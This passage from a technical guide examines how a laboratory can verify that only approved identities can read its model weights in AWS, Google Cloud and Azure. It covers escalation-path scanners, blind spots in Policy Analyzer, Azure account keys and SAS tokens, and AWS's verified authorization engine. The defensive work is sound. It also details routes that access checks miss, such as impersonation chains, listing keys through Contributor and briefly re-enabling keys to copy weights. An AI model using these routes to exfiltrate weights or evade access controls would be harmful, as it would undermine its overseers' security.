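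Suppose the tool has every edge type but ignores denies, and an explicit deny in the engineer's own policies prevents her from assuming `reader`. The tool still draws `engineer` → `reader` and reports access that she doesn't have. This false report wastes someone's time, but it doesn't hide a real route.

The reason is that adding edges can only enlarge the final set. If E is the set of real edges and E′ the set a tool uses, and both searches start from the same direct readers, then

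E ⊆ E′ implies R(E) ⊆ R(E′)

A tool can therefore include edges that don't exist and still be sound, but it may be unsound if it leaves out a real one. The initial set must also include every direct reader, because a tool that misses one also misses everyone who can reach the weights only through that reader.

Ignoring a condition can cause either error. As in external analysis, the safe choice is to assume that the condition holds in an allow statement and does not hold in a deny statement. Shevrin and Margalit follow this rule for conditions that their model doesn't recognise. But they skip unrecognised actions, so attacks that depend on them will not appear.

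Hu and Khurshid tried to deal with missing edge types systematically. They read the official documentation for more than 14,000 AWS operations and looked for those that let permissions pass from one entity to another. They extracted 219 templates from these operations, each consisting of a source type, a destination type and the operations that can connect them.

| How the attacker gains permissions | Templates |
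|---|---|
| Asks AWS to grant an identity more permissions | 15 |
| Uses one entity to have permissions granted to another | 149 |
| Joins a group or assumes a role | 6 |
| Runs code with another identity's permissions | 42 |
| Creates or resets another identity's credentials | 7 |

Assuming a role is the best-known step, but its category has the fewest templates, so a tool that followed only role assumptions would miss most of the ways that Hu and Khurshid identified. Their list will also become outdated when AWS adds operations, and somebody will then have to read the new documentation and write any further templates by hand.

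### How many known paths the tools find

The usual test set for these tools is IAM Vulnerable, which Bishop Fox created to train security testers. It installs more than 250 IAM resources in an AWS account and covers 31 ways for a principal to gain permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran three scanners on these 31 cases while testing a tool that repairs such faults. Hu and Khurshid later ran the same scanners on the same set, then on 500 synthetic cases and two configurations from real companies.

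| Tool | 31 cases, Unit 42 | 31 cases, Hu and Khurshid | 500 synthetic cases | 2 real configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 77% | 71% | 88% | Neither |
| Pacu | 68% | 68% | 80% | Neither |
| Cloudsplaining | 61% | 61% | 74% | Neither |
| TAC | Not tested | 100% | 100% | Both |

On the public test set, the best of the three established scanners missed at least seven of the 31 cases. A clean report from one of them is therefore weak evidence that nobody can reach the weights indirectly. Both real configurations contained a route of at least five steps, which suggests that the scanners have particular trouble with long routes, though two examples are very few.

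TAC's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the test sets were not as independent as Hu and Khurshid claim when they argue that success on all three rules out overfitting. They had a language model generate the synthetic cases from AWS documentation, earlier studies and all 31 IAM Vulnerable cases. The documentation and studies also informed TAC's templates. People checked every synthetic case by hand, which ensures that the routes work but doesn't make the cases independent. The strongest evidence comes from the two real configurations, whose details the researchers could not publish.

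Hu and Khurshid's account of PMapper is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. They write that it misses three categories entirely, including running code with another identity's permissions. According to Bishop Fox's comparison, however, PMapper considers the roles that services use, which are the ones such code would normally have. The three categories contain 198 of the 219 templates, yet PMapper missed only 12% of the synthetic cases. Either most of those cases can be solved through the other two categories, or PMapper covers more than Hu and Khurshid report.

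None of these scores measures false alarms, because every case contains an escalation and a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Hu and Khurshid state that all the tools they tested have perfect precision by construction, because each reports only steps whose requirements are satisfied. They did not measure precision, and the claim is doubtful for tools that, according to Bishop Fox, ignore conditions.

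A newer comparison on a personal blog, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, found that coverage ranged from 7% to 93%, partly because the tools have different purposes. PMapper detected a role trust policy that admitted everyone, but missed one that admitted a whole outside account. It might also miss the trust policy of `reader` if that policy admitted the entire corporate account. An external analyzer whose zone of trust is the weights account would report it, so the laboratory should use both tools.

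Some laboratories may want an outside auditor to check for indirect access without handing over a complete map of their cloud. Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC for customers with this concern. The customer provides a partial list of entities, then answers or declines questions about whether specific entities have certain permissions. With a limit of 100 questions, this version missed 27% of the synthetic cases. It could help an auditor find a problem, but it cannot prove that the weights are isolated, since a route may pass through an entity that the customer never disclosed.

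### Using Zelkova to decide the edges

AWS has combined the two approaches in an internal tool called Security Invariants. It uses Zelkova to determine which principals and resources can reach each other, then searches the resulting graph. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes how AWS runs the tool on new services as part of the security review before launch.

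The tool first copies the configuration of every resource in the accounts under review. It then builds a graph whose nodes are resources and their attributes. Where a policy might connect two resources, the tool runs a standard Zelkova query on the policy and uses the result to update the edge. A second program, Apache Jena, searches the whole graph for patterns that break AWS's security rules.

In Xu and colleagues' example, one role can assume a second, the second can assume a third, and the third can attach policies to the first. Whoever controls the first role can therefore assume the other two in turn and give the first role administrator permissions. Checking any single role would not reveal this. Another rule in the tool looks for test resources that can reach production resources. The laboratory could write a similar rule to find any principal outside the weights account that has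 a chain of edges to the bucket.

Using a solver to determine the edges avoids some of the errors that come from reading policy text, because Zelkova accounts for wildcards, denies and conditions. Xu and colleagues do not explain how the tool combines policies when several affect the same edge. If it checks them separately and then combines the results, it could make the mistakes that Barnett and colleagues found in that method.

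The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours by running many reviews in parallel. But one review with about 457,000 resources took more than 12 hours, and another with about 647,000 took a little over four. By the time such a review ends, its snapshot is hours old, and someone may have added an edge since.

The engineers responsible for a service must either fix each finding or show why it does not matter. They dismissed 7.0% of findings: 5.2% because another control dealt with the problem, 1.7% because the resource was only for testing, and 0.1% because the tool was wrong. The low rate of incorrect findings suggests that the tool is very precise. The figures don't measure how much access it missed, because the tool produces no finding for a route that depends on an edge type missing from its graph.

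## What Google Cloud Policy Analyzer can and cannot establish

Policy Analyzer is Google Cloud's tool for finding which principals have access to which resources. A laboratory that keeps its weights in Google Cloud can use it to check the isolation claim, but Google Cloud grants access differently from AWS, so the check has different gaps.

### How Google Cloud grants access

A role in Google Cloud is a named set of permissions, whereas a role in AWS is an identity that somebody can assume. The Storage Object Viewer role, for example, includes `storage.objects.get`, the permission to read a file. An allow policy is a list of role bindings, each of which grants one role to one or more principals and may add a condition. Software runs under service accounts, which belong to a project and are used for many of the same purposes as AWS roles.

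Resources form a tree. The organization is at the top, and below it come folders, projects and finally resources such as buckets. An allow policy at any level also applies to everything beneath it. If anc(b) contains a bucket b and everything above it, then a principal p has a grant to read the bucket when

granted(p) = ∃x ∈ anc(b), ∃β ∈ bindings(x): p ∈ members(β) ∧ `storage.objects.get` ∈ role(β) ∧ condition(β)

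Two other policy types take access away. A deny policy overrides any grant, and a principal access boundary policy limits which resources a set of principals can reach. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions*, every policy type must permit the access. If allow policies are the only source of grants, this means

allowed(p) = granted(p) ∧ ¬denied(p) ∧ boundary(p)

A Google Cloud project is a weaker boundary than an AWS account because it inherits access granted at the organization level. An administrator could let a corporate team read every bucket in the laboratory by adding one binding to the organization, without changing the weights project. AWS's organization-level policies cannot do this because they do not grant access.

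The isolation claim also needs a new definition of "outside". Users and groups belong to a company directory and not to any project, so only service accounts from the weights project count as insiders.

### A query for the weights bucket

Suppose the bucket `lab-weights` is in the project `weights`. The service account `reader`, from the same project, has the Storage Object Viewer role on the bucket. A second service account, `trainer`, from the training project, has Storage Object Creator, which allows uploads but not reads. An old grant still gives the group `audit` Storage Object Viewer on the whole organization.

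A query usually specifies one or two of three things (principals, access and resources) and returns the rest. To find the readers, the laboratory specifies the bucket and the permission, using the command format in Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*:

```
gcloud asset analyze-iam-policy --organization=123456789012 \
    --full-resource-name=//storage.googleapis.com/lab-weights \
    --permissions='storage.objects.get'
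```

Policy Analyzer returns the matching role bindings, with the principals in each and the resource whose policy contains it. Here there should be two:

| Policy on | Role | Principal | Outside the weights project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Storage Object Viewer | `reader` | No |
| Organization | Storage Object Viewer | `audit` | Yes |

If an engineer had given `trainer` the broader Storage Object Admin role so that it could overwrite files, `trainer` would also appear. Policy Analyzer does not output the last column. It has no zone of trust, so the laboratory has to separate insiders from outsiders itself.

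Google's documentation doesn't describe a solver or claim a formal proof. This matters less than it would in AWS, because an allow policy contains no deny statements and its roles are finite lists of permissions. For bindings without conditions, a program can find every match with a simple lookup. The laboratory still has to trust that Google's lookup is correct and that its data is complete. Unlike Barnett and colleagues' work on AWS, the documentation reports no comparison with real access decisions.

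### Ignored restrictions cause false alarms

Policy Analyzer reads only allow policies. Google Cloud says the controls the tool does not support include deny policies, principal access boundary policies and public access prevention, a Cloud Storage setting that blocks public access. These three controls only take access away, so ignoring them cannot make the tool miss an account that can read the weights.

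Suppose other projects still need the `audit` group's grant, so the laboratory leaves it in place and attaches to the weights project a deny policy that blocks reads by everyone except `reader`. The group can no longer read the weights, but Policy Analyzer still reports it. The query can therefore support the isolation claim only if no outsider has a grant, even one that a deny policy blocks. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* describes another command that lists the allow and deny policies of a project and everything above it, but an engineer then has to work out their combined effect.

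Ignoring boundary policies is prudent anyway, because the principal's organization controls them. The laboratory can no more rely on an outside principal's boundary policy than on the policies in an outside AWS account.

### Access that the query can miss

Access control lists are a more serious omission because they grant access. According to Google Cloud, Cloud Storage allows access if either a list or an allow policy grants it. A list can apply to a single file. Google Cloud gives the example of a bucket whose allow policy admits only a few readers but which contains a file made public by its own list. Policy Analyzer would not report that public access.

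This can happen under a common default access list, `projectPrivate`, which lets anyone with the Viewer role on the project read each new file. An engineer given that role to see the project's settings could also read the weights, and the query results might not include her.

Uniform bucket-level access closes this gap by switching off access control lists for a bucket and its files, so that only allow policies can grant access. If someone disables the setting within 90 days, the files get their old lists back. After 90 consecutive days, nobody can disable it. The organization can also require the setting from the start. A Google Cloud metric counts the requests in the past 24 months that needed a file's list. If the count is zero, nobody used such a list in that period, but a list that admits an outsider may still exist.

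When uniform bucket-level access is on, engineers can create managed folders, which have their own allow policies. Google Cloud's *Managed folders* explains that a grant on a managed folder covers every file whose name begins with the folder's path. The query above may miss such a grant because it searches policies on the bucket and its ancestors, and the folder is below the bucket. According to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.asset.v1*, the option `--expand-resources` extends the results to lower resources. The laboratory should check that the expanded results include managed folders by granting a test identity access to one.

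The scope of the query can also hide access. Policy Analyzer reads only the policies on the chosen project, folder or organization and on everything under it. If the engineer replaced `--organization` with `--project=weights`, the `audit` group would disappear from the results even though it would still have access. The AWS external analyzer behaves the opposite way, reporting more when its zone of trust is narrower. The weights team therefore needs permission to query the whole organization, which it may not have by default.

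### Conditions and groups

If a binding has a condition, there are three possible results:

- **True:** Policy Analyzer includes the binding and marks the condition `TRUE`.
- **False:** Policy Analyzer leaves the binding out.
- **Impossible to evaluate:** Policy Analyzer includes the binding and marks the condition `CONDITIONAL`.

For the isolation claim, the laboratory should treat `CONDITIONAL` as access. Policy Analyzer evaluates only conditions on resource attributes or the time of the request, and it evaluates time conditions only if the engineer supplies a time. Omitting the time is safer, because a query for noon would leave out a binding that lets a contractor read the weights only in the evening, while a query without a time should return that binding as `CONDITIONAL`.

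Policy Analyzer may miss bindings that have conditions on file names. A binding on the bucket can be limited to files whose names begin with "model-7", but the query names only the bucket. If Policy Analyzer tests the condition against the bucket's name, the condition will be false, and the results will omit a binding that allows reads. The documentation is unclear on this, so it is worth testing.

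Policy Analyzer has an option to list the members of any group named in a binding, up to 1,000 per group. The list for a larger group is incomplete, but the results still name the group, so an engineer who checks groups as well as individuals will see the grant. The laboratory should count any group as an outside principal, because whoever manages the group's membership can add a new reader without editing a policy.

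### Incomplete and outdated results

In the web console, Policy Analyzer stops an unfinished query after one minute, shows what it has found and warns that the results are incomplete. Programs that call Policy Analyzer can also receive partial results if they set a short time limit. The `fullyExplored` field in the response is true only if the analysis finished. The response also lists errors, for instance when the caller lacks permission to examine something. A script that checks for outside readers should fail unless `fullyExplored` is true.

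Google describes data freshness as best effort. Almost all policy updates appear within minutes, but Google Cloud's *Asset types* warns that policy data can be about 36 hours late, data on some IAM resources can be up to seven days old, and the underlying inventory can in rare cases miss an update. If the seven-day figure applies to custom roles, an engineer could add `storage.objects.get` to one and Policy Analyzer might not show the new readers for a week.

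Each organization gets 20 free Policy Analyzer queries a day, fewer than the 24 needed to check one bucket hourly. More queries require the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, a paid Google security product. Even then, Google Cloud sets default quotas of 100 queries a minute and 1,000 a day for each project that sends them. Unlike the AWS analyzers, Policy Analyzer runs only when someone submits a query. The laboratory can save a query for reuse but has to schedule the checks itself.

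### Who can impersonate a reader

A person who can impersonate `reader` can read the weights without appearing in the results so far. Policy Analyzer's `--analyze-service-account-impersonation` option looks for such people. For each service account in the results, it runs one more query to find who has any of six permissions on that account.

| Permission (after `iam.serviceAccounts.`) | What it lets the holder do |
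|---|---|
| `getAccessToken` | Obtain temporary credentials for the service account |
| `getOpenIdToken` | Obtain a token that proves the service account's identity to other services |
| `actAs` | Attach the service account to a machine or job, which then runs with its permissions |
| `signBlob` | Sign data as the service account |
| `signJwt` | Sign a token as the service account |
| `implicitDelegation` | Obtain credentials for another account through this one |

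To see how far this reaches, suppose that `deployer`, a second service account in the weights project, can get access tokens for `reader`. `build`, a service account in the corporate project, can get access tokens for `deployer`. Neither has permission to read the bucket. Going by the documented behaviour, the analysis proceeds as follows:

1. The main query finds that `reader` can read the bucket.
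2. The additional query on `reader` finds `deployer`.
3. There is no additional query on `deployer`, because it was not among the results of the main query.

The results therefore omit `build`, the only outsider in the chain. The option computes R₁ in the notation of the backward search for indirect access, but `build` first appears in R₂. The laboratory can continue the search by hand, running a new query on each newly found service account until a round finds no one new. Dhull (2023), in *Detect Transitive Access To Sensitive Google Cloud Resources*, recommends repeating manual searches this way and notes that a chain can be arbitrarily long.

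Dhull also pointed out that the six permissions do not include `iam.serviceAccounts.setIamPolicy`. Someone with this permission on `reader` cannot impersonate that account immediately, but can edit its allow policy to give themselves `getAccessToken` and then impersonate it. Google's current documentation still lists the same six permissions and states that the analysis considers only these.

The permission to create a key for a service account, `iam.serviceAccountKeys.create`, is not on the list either. A key is a lasting credential, and as Dhull explains, whoever holds one can authenticate as the service account without any permissions on it. A query can check up to ten roles and permissions, so the laboratory can include all eight in each round's query. The query finds people who could create a key, but not those who already have a copy of one.

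Separate queries are needed to find principals who can grant themselves access. A principal with `storage.buckets.setIamPolicy` can do this by changing the bucket's allow policy, and similar permissions exist for the project, its folders and the organization. Policy Analyzer also does not cover the access rules inside Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for running groups of programs on shared machines. Anyone those rules allow to start a program may be able to use the service account it runs under.

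Google Cloud says a separate feature, lateral movement insights, identifies roles that let a service account in one project impersonate a service account in another. It should flag `build`'s role on `deployer`, but Google's description doesn't cover an engineer who can impersonate `reader` from her own user account.

### Agent identities

In Google Cloud, an AI agent can have its own identity, and a binding can apply to one agent or a set of agents. One set contains every agent in the organization's trust domain, so a single careless binding could let all the laboratory's agents read the weights.

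When an engineer asks what a particular agent can access, Policy Analyzer returns only bindings that name the agent itself or one of four kinds of set that include it: all agents in the trust domain, those on the same platform, those in the same container (such as a project), or those that share both platform and container. The results would omit access granted any other way, such as through a group. For an identity from an outside system that Google Cloud accepts, the search covers only grants to the entire pool that the identity belongs to.

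Google describes these limits for searches that start from the principal. The laboratory should therefore start its search from the bucket, as in the query above, and treat a set of agents as it would treat a group.

### Policy Troubleshooter and Policy Simulator

Policy Troubleshooter can help sort out the false alarms. An engineer gives it one principal, one resource and one permission, and it evaluates the allow, deny and principal access boundary policies together. In the earlier example, she could enter the address of somebody in the `audit` group and confirm that the deny policy on the weights project blocks the read.

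The engineer could not enter the group itself, because Policy Troubleshooter accepts only users, service accounts and sets of service accounts. Like a test request, each check also covers only one case. If she lacks permission to see a relevant policy, the result for that policy type is "Unknown". This will usually happen with boundary policies on outsiders, because another organization controls those policies. The laboratory should assume that they permit access.

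Policy Simulator previews a change to an allow policy, but it is poorly suited to checking isolation. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* explains that the tool replays the access attempts of the last 90 days under the current and proposed policies and reports the differences. If an engineer proposes to give all corporate staff read access to the weights bucket, and none of them has tried to read it in that period, Policy Simulator reports no access gained. An AWS preview analyses the proposed policy itself, so it would show the new access even if no one had tried to use it.

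The simulator is better at its main purpose, warning engineers before they remove access that somebody needs. For instance, the laboratory could use it before deleting the `audit` group's binding. But it cannot evaluate bindings with conditions, and it fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries for the 90 days, or about 55 a day. A busy laboratory could easily exceed that limit, because a simulation for a bucket uses the logs of the whole project, and one for the organization's policy uses the logs of the whole organization.

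## What Azure offers for the same question

Microsoft Azure keeps identities and storage in separate structures, so the laboratory cannot use the isolation claim there as it stands. Users, groups and software identities belong to a tenant, which is the customer's directory in the Microsoft Entra ID service. Azure calls files blobs and keeps them in containers within a storage account, which belongs to a subscription. Despite its name, a storage account contains no identities.

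In AWS, the account number in a principal's identifier shows whether that principal is an outsider. But an Azure user belongs to no subscription and may have roles in several subscriptions or none. The laboratory could treat the whole tenant as the inside, but that would make every employee an insider, as an organization-wide zone of trust does in AWS.

### A list of permitted readers

The practical alternative is to write down who may read the weights. Suppose the storage account is called `labweights`, and the list of permitted identities, P, contains only `reader`, the identity of the machines that serve the model. The isolation claim becomes

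∀q: reads(q) ∧ allowed(q) ⇒ id(q) ∈ P

Here q is a request to `labweights`, and id(q) is the Entra identity behind it.

Some requests have no identity behind them. According to Microsoft's *Authorize requests to Azure Storage*, blobs also support requests authorized with the storage account's key, and anonymous public reads. Let K be true if the storage account accepts its keys, and A if it allows anonymous reads of the weights container. For a read request,

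allowed(q) = role(id(q)) ∨ (K ∧ key(q)) ∨ (A ∧ anonymous(q))

The first term is true if the identity's roles let it read. The second covers requests signed with an account key, including those that use a signature made earlier with the key. If either K or A can be true, the claim is false, because the caller could be anyone. The laboratory must therefore prove that neither K nor A can be true and that every identity whose roles allow reads is on the list.

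The formula leaves out network rules, which can only refuse requests. It also covers only ordinary storage accounts. In an account with a hierarchical namespace, which provides real folders, access control lists on files and folders can also grant reads, and the laboratory would have to check those separately.

### How roles reach a blob

Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* describes a role assignment as a combination of a principal, a role and a scope. The scope can be a single resource, a resource group (a set of resources within a subscription), a subscription or a management group (a set of subscriptions). As in Google Cloud, an assignment applies to everything within its scope, so a principal with a suitable role on a management group that contains the weights can access them.

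Azure separates permissions to manage a resource from permissions to use the data in it:

management permissions = Actions − NotActions

data permissions = DataActions − NotDataActions

Reading a blob with an Entra identity requires a data permission. The built-in Storage Blob Data Reader role includes this permission, but Contributor does not, even though it lets its holder manage nearly everything in a subscription.

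The subtraction applies only within one role and doesn't block access that another role grants. Azure adds up all of a principal's assignments, so if one role leaves out reading blobs and another includes it, the principal can read them. Azure also has deny assignments, which it checks first and which override any role. But the ones listed on its access page come from Azure Blueprints or managed applications, two ways of deploying ready-made sets of resources, so the laboratory may not be able to write its own as it can in AWS.

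Group membership is transitive. If the group `audit` has a data role and somebody adds the group `finance` to it, everyone in `finance` can read the weights. The customer may also have added guests from other organizations to its directory, and they can hold roles just as employees can. The list of permitted readers covers both cases, because any identity not on it counts as an outsider, whatever its directory or group.

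A person can also be eligible for a role without holding it. She has no access until she activates the role, but depending on the settings, she may be able to do that without anyone's approval. So the laboratory should count her as a reader, even though her access is technically indirect.

### Readers without a data role

Several roles, including Contributor, give no data access through Entra ID but do include the permission `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/listkeys/action`. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* explains that anyone with this permission can obtain the account keys and use them to access all the data in the storage account. A request signed with a key carries no Entra token, so Azure doesn't check it against role assignments or deny assignments.

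Anyone with the key can also create shared access signatures (SAS), tokens that give whoever holds them limited access for a limited time. A service SAS covers one storage service, and an account SAS can cover several. Both kinds can be made on the key holder's own computer, so Azure has no list of them. A user delegation SAS depends on an Entra identity instead of the key, so it makes sense to treat a request with one as a request by the identity that issued it. If `reader` gives such a token to a stranger, the result is much the same as if it had copied the weights and sent them, which no access policy would prevent.

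Suppose the laboratory has let its arrangements drift, and the following people and programs have some connection to `labweights`.

| Who | What they have | Appears among data-role holders? | Can read if keys work? | Can read if keys are disabled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reader` | Storage Blob Data Reader on `labweights` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `audit`, a group | The same role on the management group | If the list includes inherited roles | Yes | Yes |
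| `consultant`, a guest | The same role on the resource group | If the list includes inherited roles | Yes | Yes |
| `ops` | Contributor on the subscription | No | Yes, with a key | Only after enabling keys again |
| `oncall` | Eligibility for Storage Blob Data Reader | Not among active holders | After activation | After activation |
| A former contractor | An unexpired account SAS | No | Yes | No |
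| A partner company | An unexpired user delegation SAS from `reader` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anybody, if the container is public | Nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

An engineer who lists only the data roles assigned directly on `labweights` will find `reader` and conclude that the claim holds. If she includes inherited roles, she will also find `audit` and `consultant`, but still miss `ops`, the contractor and the public.

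### What disabling shared keys removes

The laboratory can set the storage account's `AllowSharedKeyAccess` property to false, which makes K false. Azure then rejects every request signed with an account key, and every service SAS and account SAS. In the example, the contractor loses access and `ops` loses its immediate access. Anonymous reads still work if someone has enabled them on both the storage account and the container, so A needs a separate check. User delegation SAS tokens also still work.

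The property has no value until somebody sets it, and Microsoft states that Azure treats the missing value as permission to use keys. A script that searches for storage accounts where the property is true would therefore miss those that nobody has configured. A search in Azure Resource Graph, Microsoft's service for querying resources, has to include both cases:

```
resources
| where type =~ 'microsoft.storage/storageaccounts'
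| where isnull(properties.allowSharedKeyAccess)
    or properties.allowSharedKeyAccess == true
| project name, subscriptionId
```

The roles that can disable keys can also re-enable and list them. Disabling the keys therefore adds one step for `ops`, which must enable them before it can list them and download the weights. To prevent this, the laboratory can use Azure Policy, a service that enforces rules about how resources are configured. A built-in policy refuses any change that would allow shared keys if its effect is set to "deny" rather than "audit", which only reports violations. The policy can take up to 30 minutes to come into force, and anyone who can edit or remove it can undo the protection.

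If the laboratory enables keys again, the contractor's token will also work again unless it has expired. The laboratory should therefore regenerate the keys as well, which permanently invalidates tokens signed with the old ones.

Some Azure services can reach storage only with shared keys and will lose access when the laboratory disables those keys. Storage logs can show in advance which clients would be affected, but they don't distinguish between kinds of shared access signature (SAS), so a client that uses a user delegation SAS may appear to be affected when it isn't. Someone may also have a key even if the logs show no key requests for a week.

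### Checking access in the Azure portal

The Check access feature in the Azure portal checks one identity's access to one resource at a time. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, it shows the role and deny assignments that apply at the chosen scope, including inherited ones, and puts eligible assignments on a separate tab. It leaves out assignments below that scope, so if `consultant` had a data role only on the container that holds the weights, a check on `labweights` would not show it.

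If the result is empty, that identity has no active role on the storage account or above it. It may still have a role on a container, or hold a key or a SAS. For `ops`, the result shows only "Contributor", and the engineer has to know that this role can list keys.

The Role assignments tab shows who has a role at a scope. Microsoft's *List Azure role assignments using the Azure portal* warns that the tab omits assignments authorized by a service provider through Azure Lighthouse, which lets an outside company manage a customer's subscriptions from its own tenant. If the laboratory outsourced some administration, an employee of the provider might be able to list the storage keys without appearing on the tab. With the right licence, the tab also shows eligible assignments for management groups, subscriptions and resource groups. Microsoft does not mention this view for individual resources,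 so eligibility granted directly on `labweights` needs a separate check.

### Querying all role assignments

Resource Graph can search many subscriptions at once. *Announcing AuthorizationResources in Azure Resource Graph* (snaheth, 2023), a post on Microsoft's governance blog, introduced a table of role assignments, role definitions and classic administrators (an older kind of subscription administrator). An engineer can join the assignments to the definitions to find each principal whose role includes a read permission or the permission to list keys, and the scope of the assignment. The announcement doesn't mention eligible assignments, keys or SAS tokens. A group appears as a single principal, so the engineer has to look up its members in Entra ID, including members of nested groups.

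An empty result may mean that the engineer lacked permission to read the relevant resources. Microsoft states that Resource Graph returns nothing about resources that the caller can't read. If a program queries five subscriptions but has access to only three, it gets results for those three with no indication that any are missing. Google's Policy Analyzer at least has a field that shows whether its analysis finished. The laboratory should run the query under an identity that can read the whole hierarchy, from the top management group down. It can test the query by giving a harmless identity one data role on the top management group and another on a single container, then checking that both assignments appear.

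Azure notifies Resource Graph when a resource changes, and regular full scans catch changes that the notifications missed. Microsoft's overview of Resource Graph gives no maximum delay. Resource Graph also keeps a record of configuration changes for 14 days. This record could reveal an insider who enabled shared keys for a few minutes, copied the weights and disabled the keys again, as long as somebody checks it within that time.

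### Defender for Cloud and the retired Permissions Management

Microsoft Defender for Cloud provides more than a list of assignments. Microsoft says the paid Cloud Security Posture Management plan evaluates what identities can do in Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. An engineer can use Cloud Security Explorer to search for identities with access to a particular resource. Attack path analysis shows how an attacker could reach that resource, for example by taking over a machine exposed to the internet and using that machine's identity. The plan also recommends removing guests and inactive accounts that still have access.

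Microsoft promises "a complete mapping of all your cloud entitlements" from the explorer, but its description doesn't define "complete" or list the kinds of step that attack path analysis recognises. The description also doesn't specify whether permission to list a storage account's keys counts as access to the blobs. The laboratory could check this by giving a test identity the Contributor role and searching for everyone with access to `labweights`.

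If Defender reports no attack path, it has found none of the patterns it checks for. Like the open-source graph tools, it can miss a real route that includes a kind of step it doesn't model. AzureHound can serve as a second check, especially for changes to groups and for people who can run code on the machines that use `reader`.

Older Azure guides often recommend Entra Permissions Management, which Microsoft acquired with CloudKnox in 2021 and has since retired. Microsoft announced the retirement in April 2025 and later postponed it by a month (Dadzie, *Important change announcement*, 2025). Support ended on 1 November 2025, and Dadzie warned in *11 days remaining* (2025) that Microsoft would automatically remove customers who had not asked for an extension. Microsoft directs customers who need advanced features to a product from Delinea.

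*The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (Goldstein, 2025) lists identity discovery, permission visibility and entitlement governance among the old product's features that remain in Defender. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) nevertheless describes the product as withdrawn without a direct replacement.

### Formal analysis of Azure roles

None of the Microsoft documentation described above mentions a solver, but researchers outside the company have applied one to Azure roles. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) join each role assignment to its role definition and translate the result into a formula. Their open-source tool, Quacky, can then determine whether one set of assignments allows requests that another does not, as Zelkova does for AWS policies. It can also count those requests.

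The laboratory could check the roles on `labweights` with the same kind of upper bound as for the weights bucket. Here X is the formula for all role assignments that apply to the storage account, and Y allows every request except reads by identities outside P. If no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, no role assignment lets an identity outside P read the weights.

Eiers and colleagues tried the method on five of Azure's built-in roles, two for virtual machines and three for blobs. Given rules about which actions apply to which resources, Quacky analyzed each blob role in less than four seconds. It counted about 2⁸⁰⁷ different requests allowed by Storage Blob Data Reader and about 2⁸¹⁰ allowed by Storage Blob Data Owner. The counts are so large because they treat every string of up to 250 characters as a potential name. The counts put the roles in a sensible order, but isolation depends only on whether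 the number of forbidden reads is zero. The researchers call the Azure part a proof of concept. They did not test it on a real customer's assignments or compare its results with Azure's own decisions.

Their definition of a role also needs care. It puts management and data actions into one set and subtracts all the exclusions together:

(Actions ∪ DataActions) \ (NotActions ∪ NotDataActions)

Suppose a custom Azure role allows all management actions except `Microsoft.Storage/*`, which it lists under `NotActions`, and also includes the data action for reading blobs. Anyone with this role can read blobs, because `NotActions` only affects management permissions. But the data action's name also begins with `Microsoft.Storage/`, so a program that applied the exclusion to both kinds of action would miss this access. Subtracting exclusions from each kind separately, as Azure does, avoids the error.

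Wildcards can also hide the permission to list keys, since `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/*` includes it without naming it. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) presents a compiler that expands any wildcard in an Azure role into the exact list of actions it grants. An engineer could search that list for `listkeys` instead of relying on the role's name. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) ranks identities by how much they can reconfigure and how widely they could steal data. This ranking helps a security team decide which identities to investigate first, but a low score doesn't prove that an identity can't read a particular storage account.

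Quacky's Azure model covers role definitions and assignments, but not deny assignments, account keys or anonymous access. Leaving out deny assignments can only cause false alarms, but leaving out keys and anonymous access could cause the analysis to miss someone who can read the weights. A proof about roles therefore also needs a check that K and A are both false.

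## Errors in the model, the definitions and the collected data

A solver may report that no request satisfies the formula for an outside read of the weights. The laboratory can then conclude that the weights are safe from such requests only if the formula matches how the cloud makes decisions, the question covers every outsider and every kind of read, the tool has collected every relevant policy, and the solver's result is correct. Each condition can fail on its own, and published evidence from AWS's systems addresses all four.

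### The engine that decides requests

In early 2024, AWS replaced its authorization engine, the program that decides whether to allow each request. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that the old engine had become hard to change without the risk of altering decisions that customers relied on. They wanted a new engine that made the same decisions and that they could prove correct after each change.

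The team first needed a specification, a precise description of the right answer for every list of policies and every request. They worked it out from the old engine's code and documentation. They then wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that

∀P, q: engine(P, q) = spec(P, q)

Here P is a list of policies, q is a request, and the answer is allow, implicit deny or explicit deny.

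One of the team's proofs covers wildcard matching. The specification defines it in a few lines, where a star either matches nothing more or matches one character and is then applied again to the rest of the string. People can check this definition by reading it, but a program that followed it literally could take exponential time. The engine uses a faster method that runs in quadratic time, and the proof shows that both methods give the same result for every pattern and every string. The team also proved 52 properties of the specification, for instance that an explicit deny overrides any allow and that two stars in a row match the same strings as one.

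These proofs cannot show that the specification describes the old engine correctly, so the team tested that separately. AWS would refuse nearly all randomly generated requests, so the team wrote generators that made policies and requests likely to match. These tests revealed 13 differences, which the team corrected. Throughout 2023, AWS also ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, starting with 0.1% of them and eventually covering them all. This revealed seven more mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the proofs, but the old engine used them. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcard patterns and Unicode text.

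The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live requests, about twelve days' worth at a billion decisions per second. AWS then switched to the new engine, kept the old one running for another month to compare them, and found no differences.

| What has to match | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Dafny program and the specification | Proof for every input |
| The Java code that AWS runs and the Dafny program | Tests, automatic checks and human review |
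| The real Java libraries and their descriptions in the proof | Assumed in the proof, then tested on live requests |
| The specification and the old engine | Agreement on 10¹⁵ live requests |
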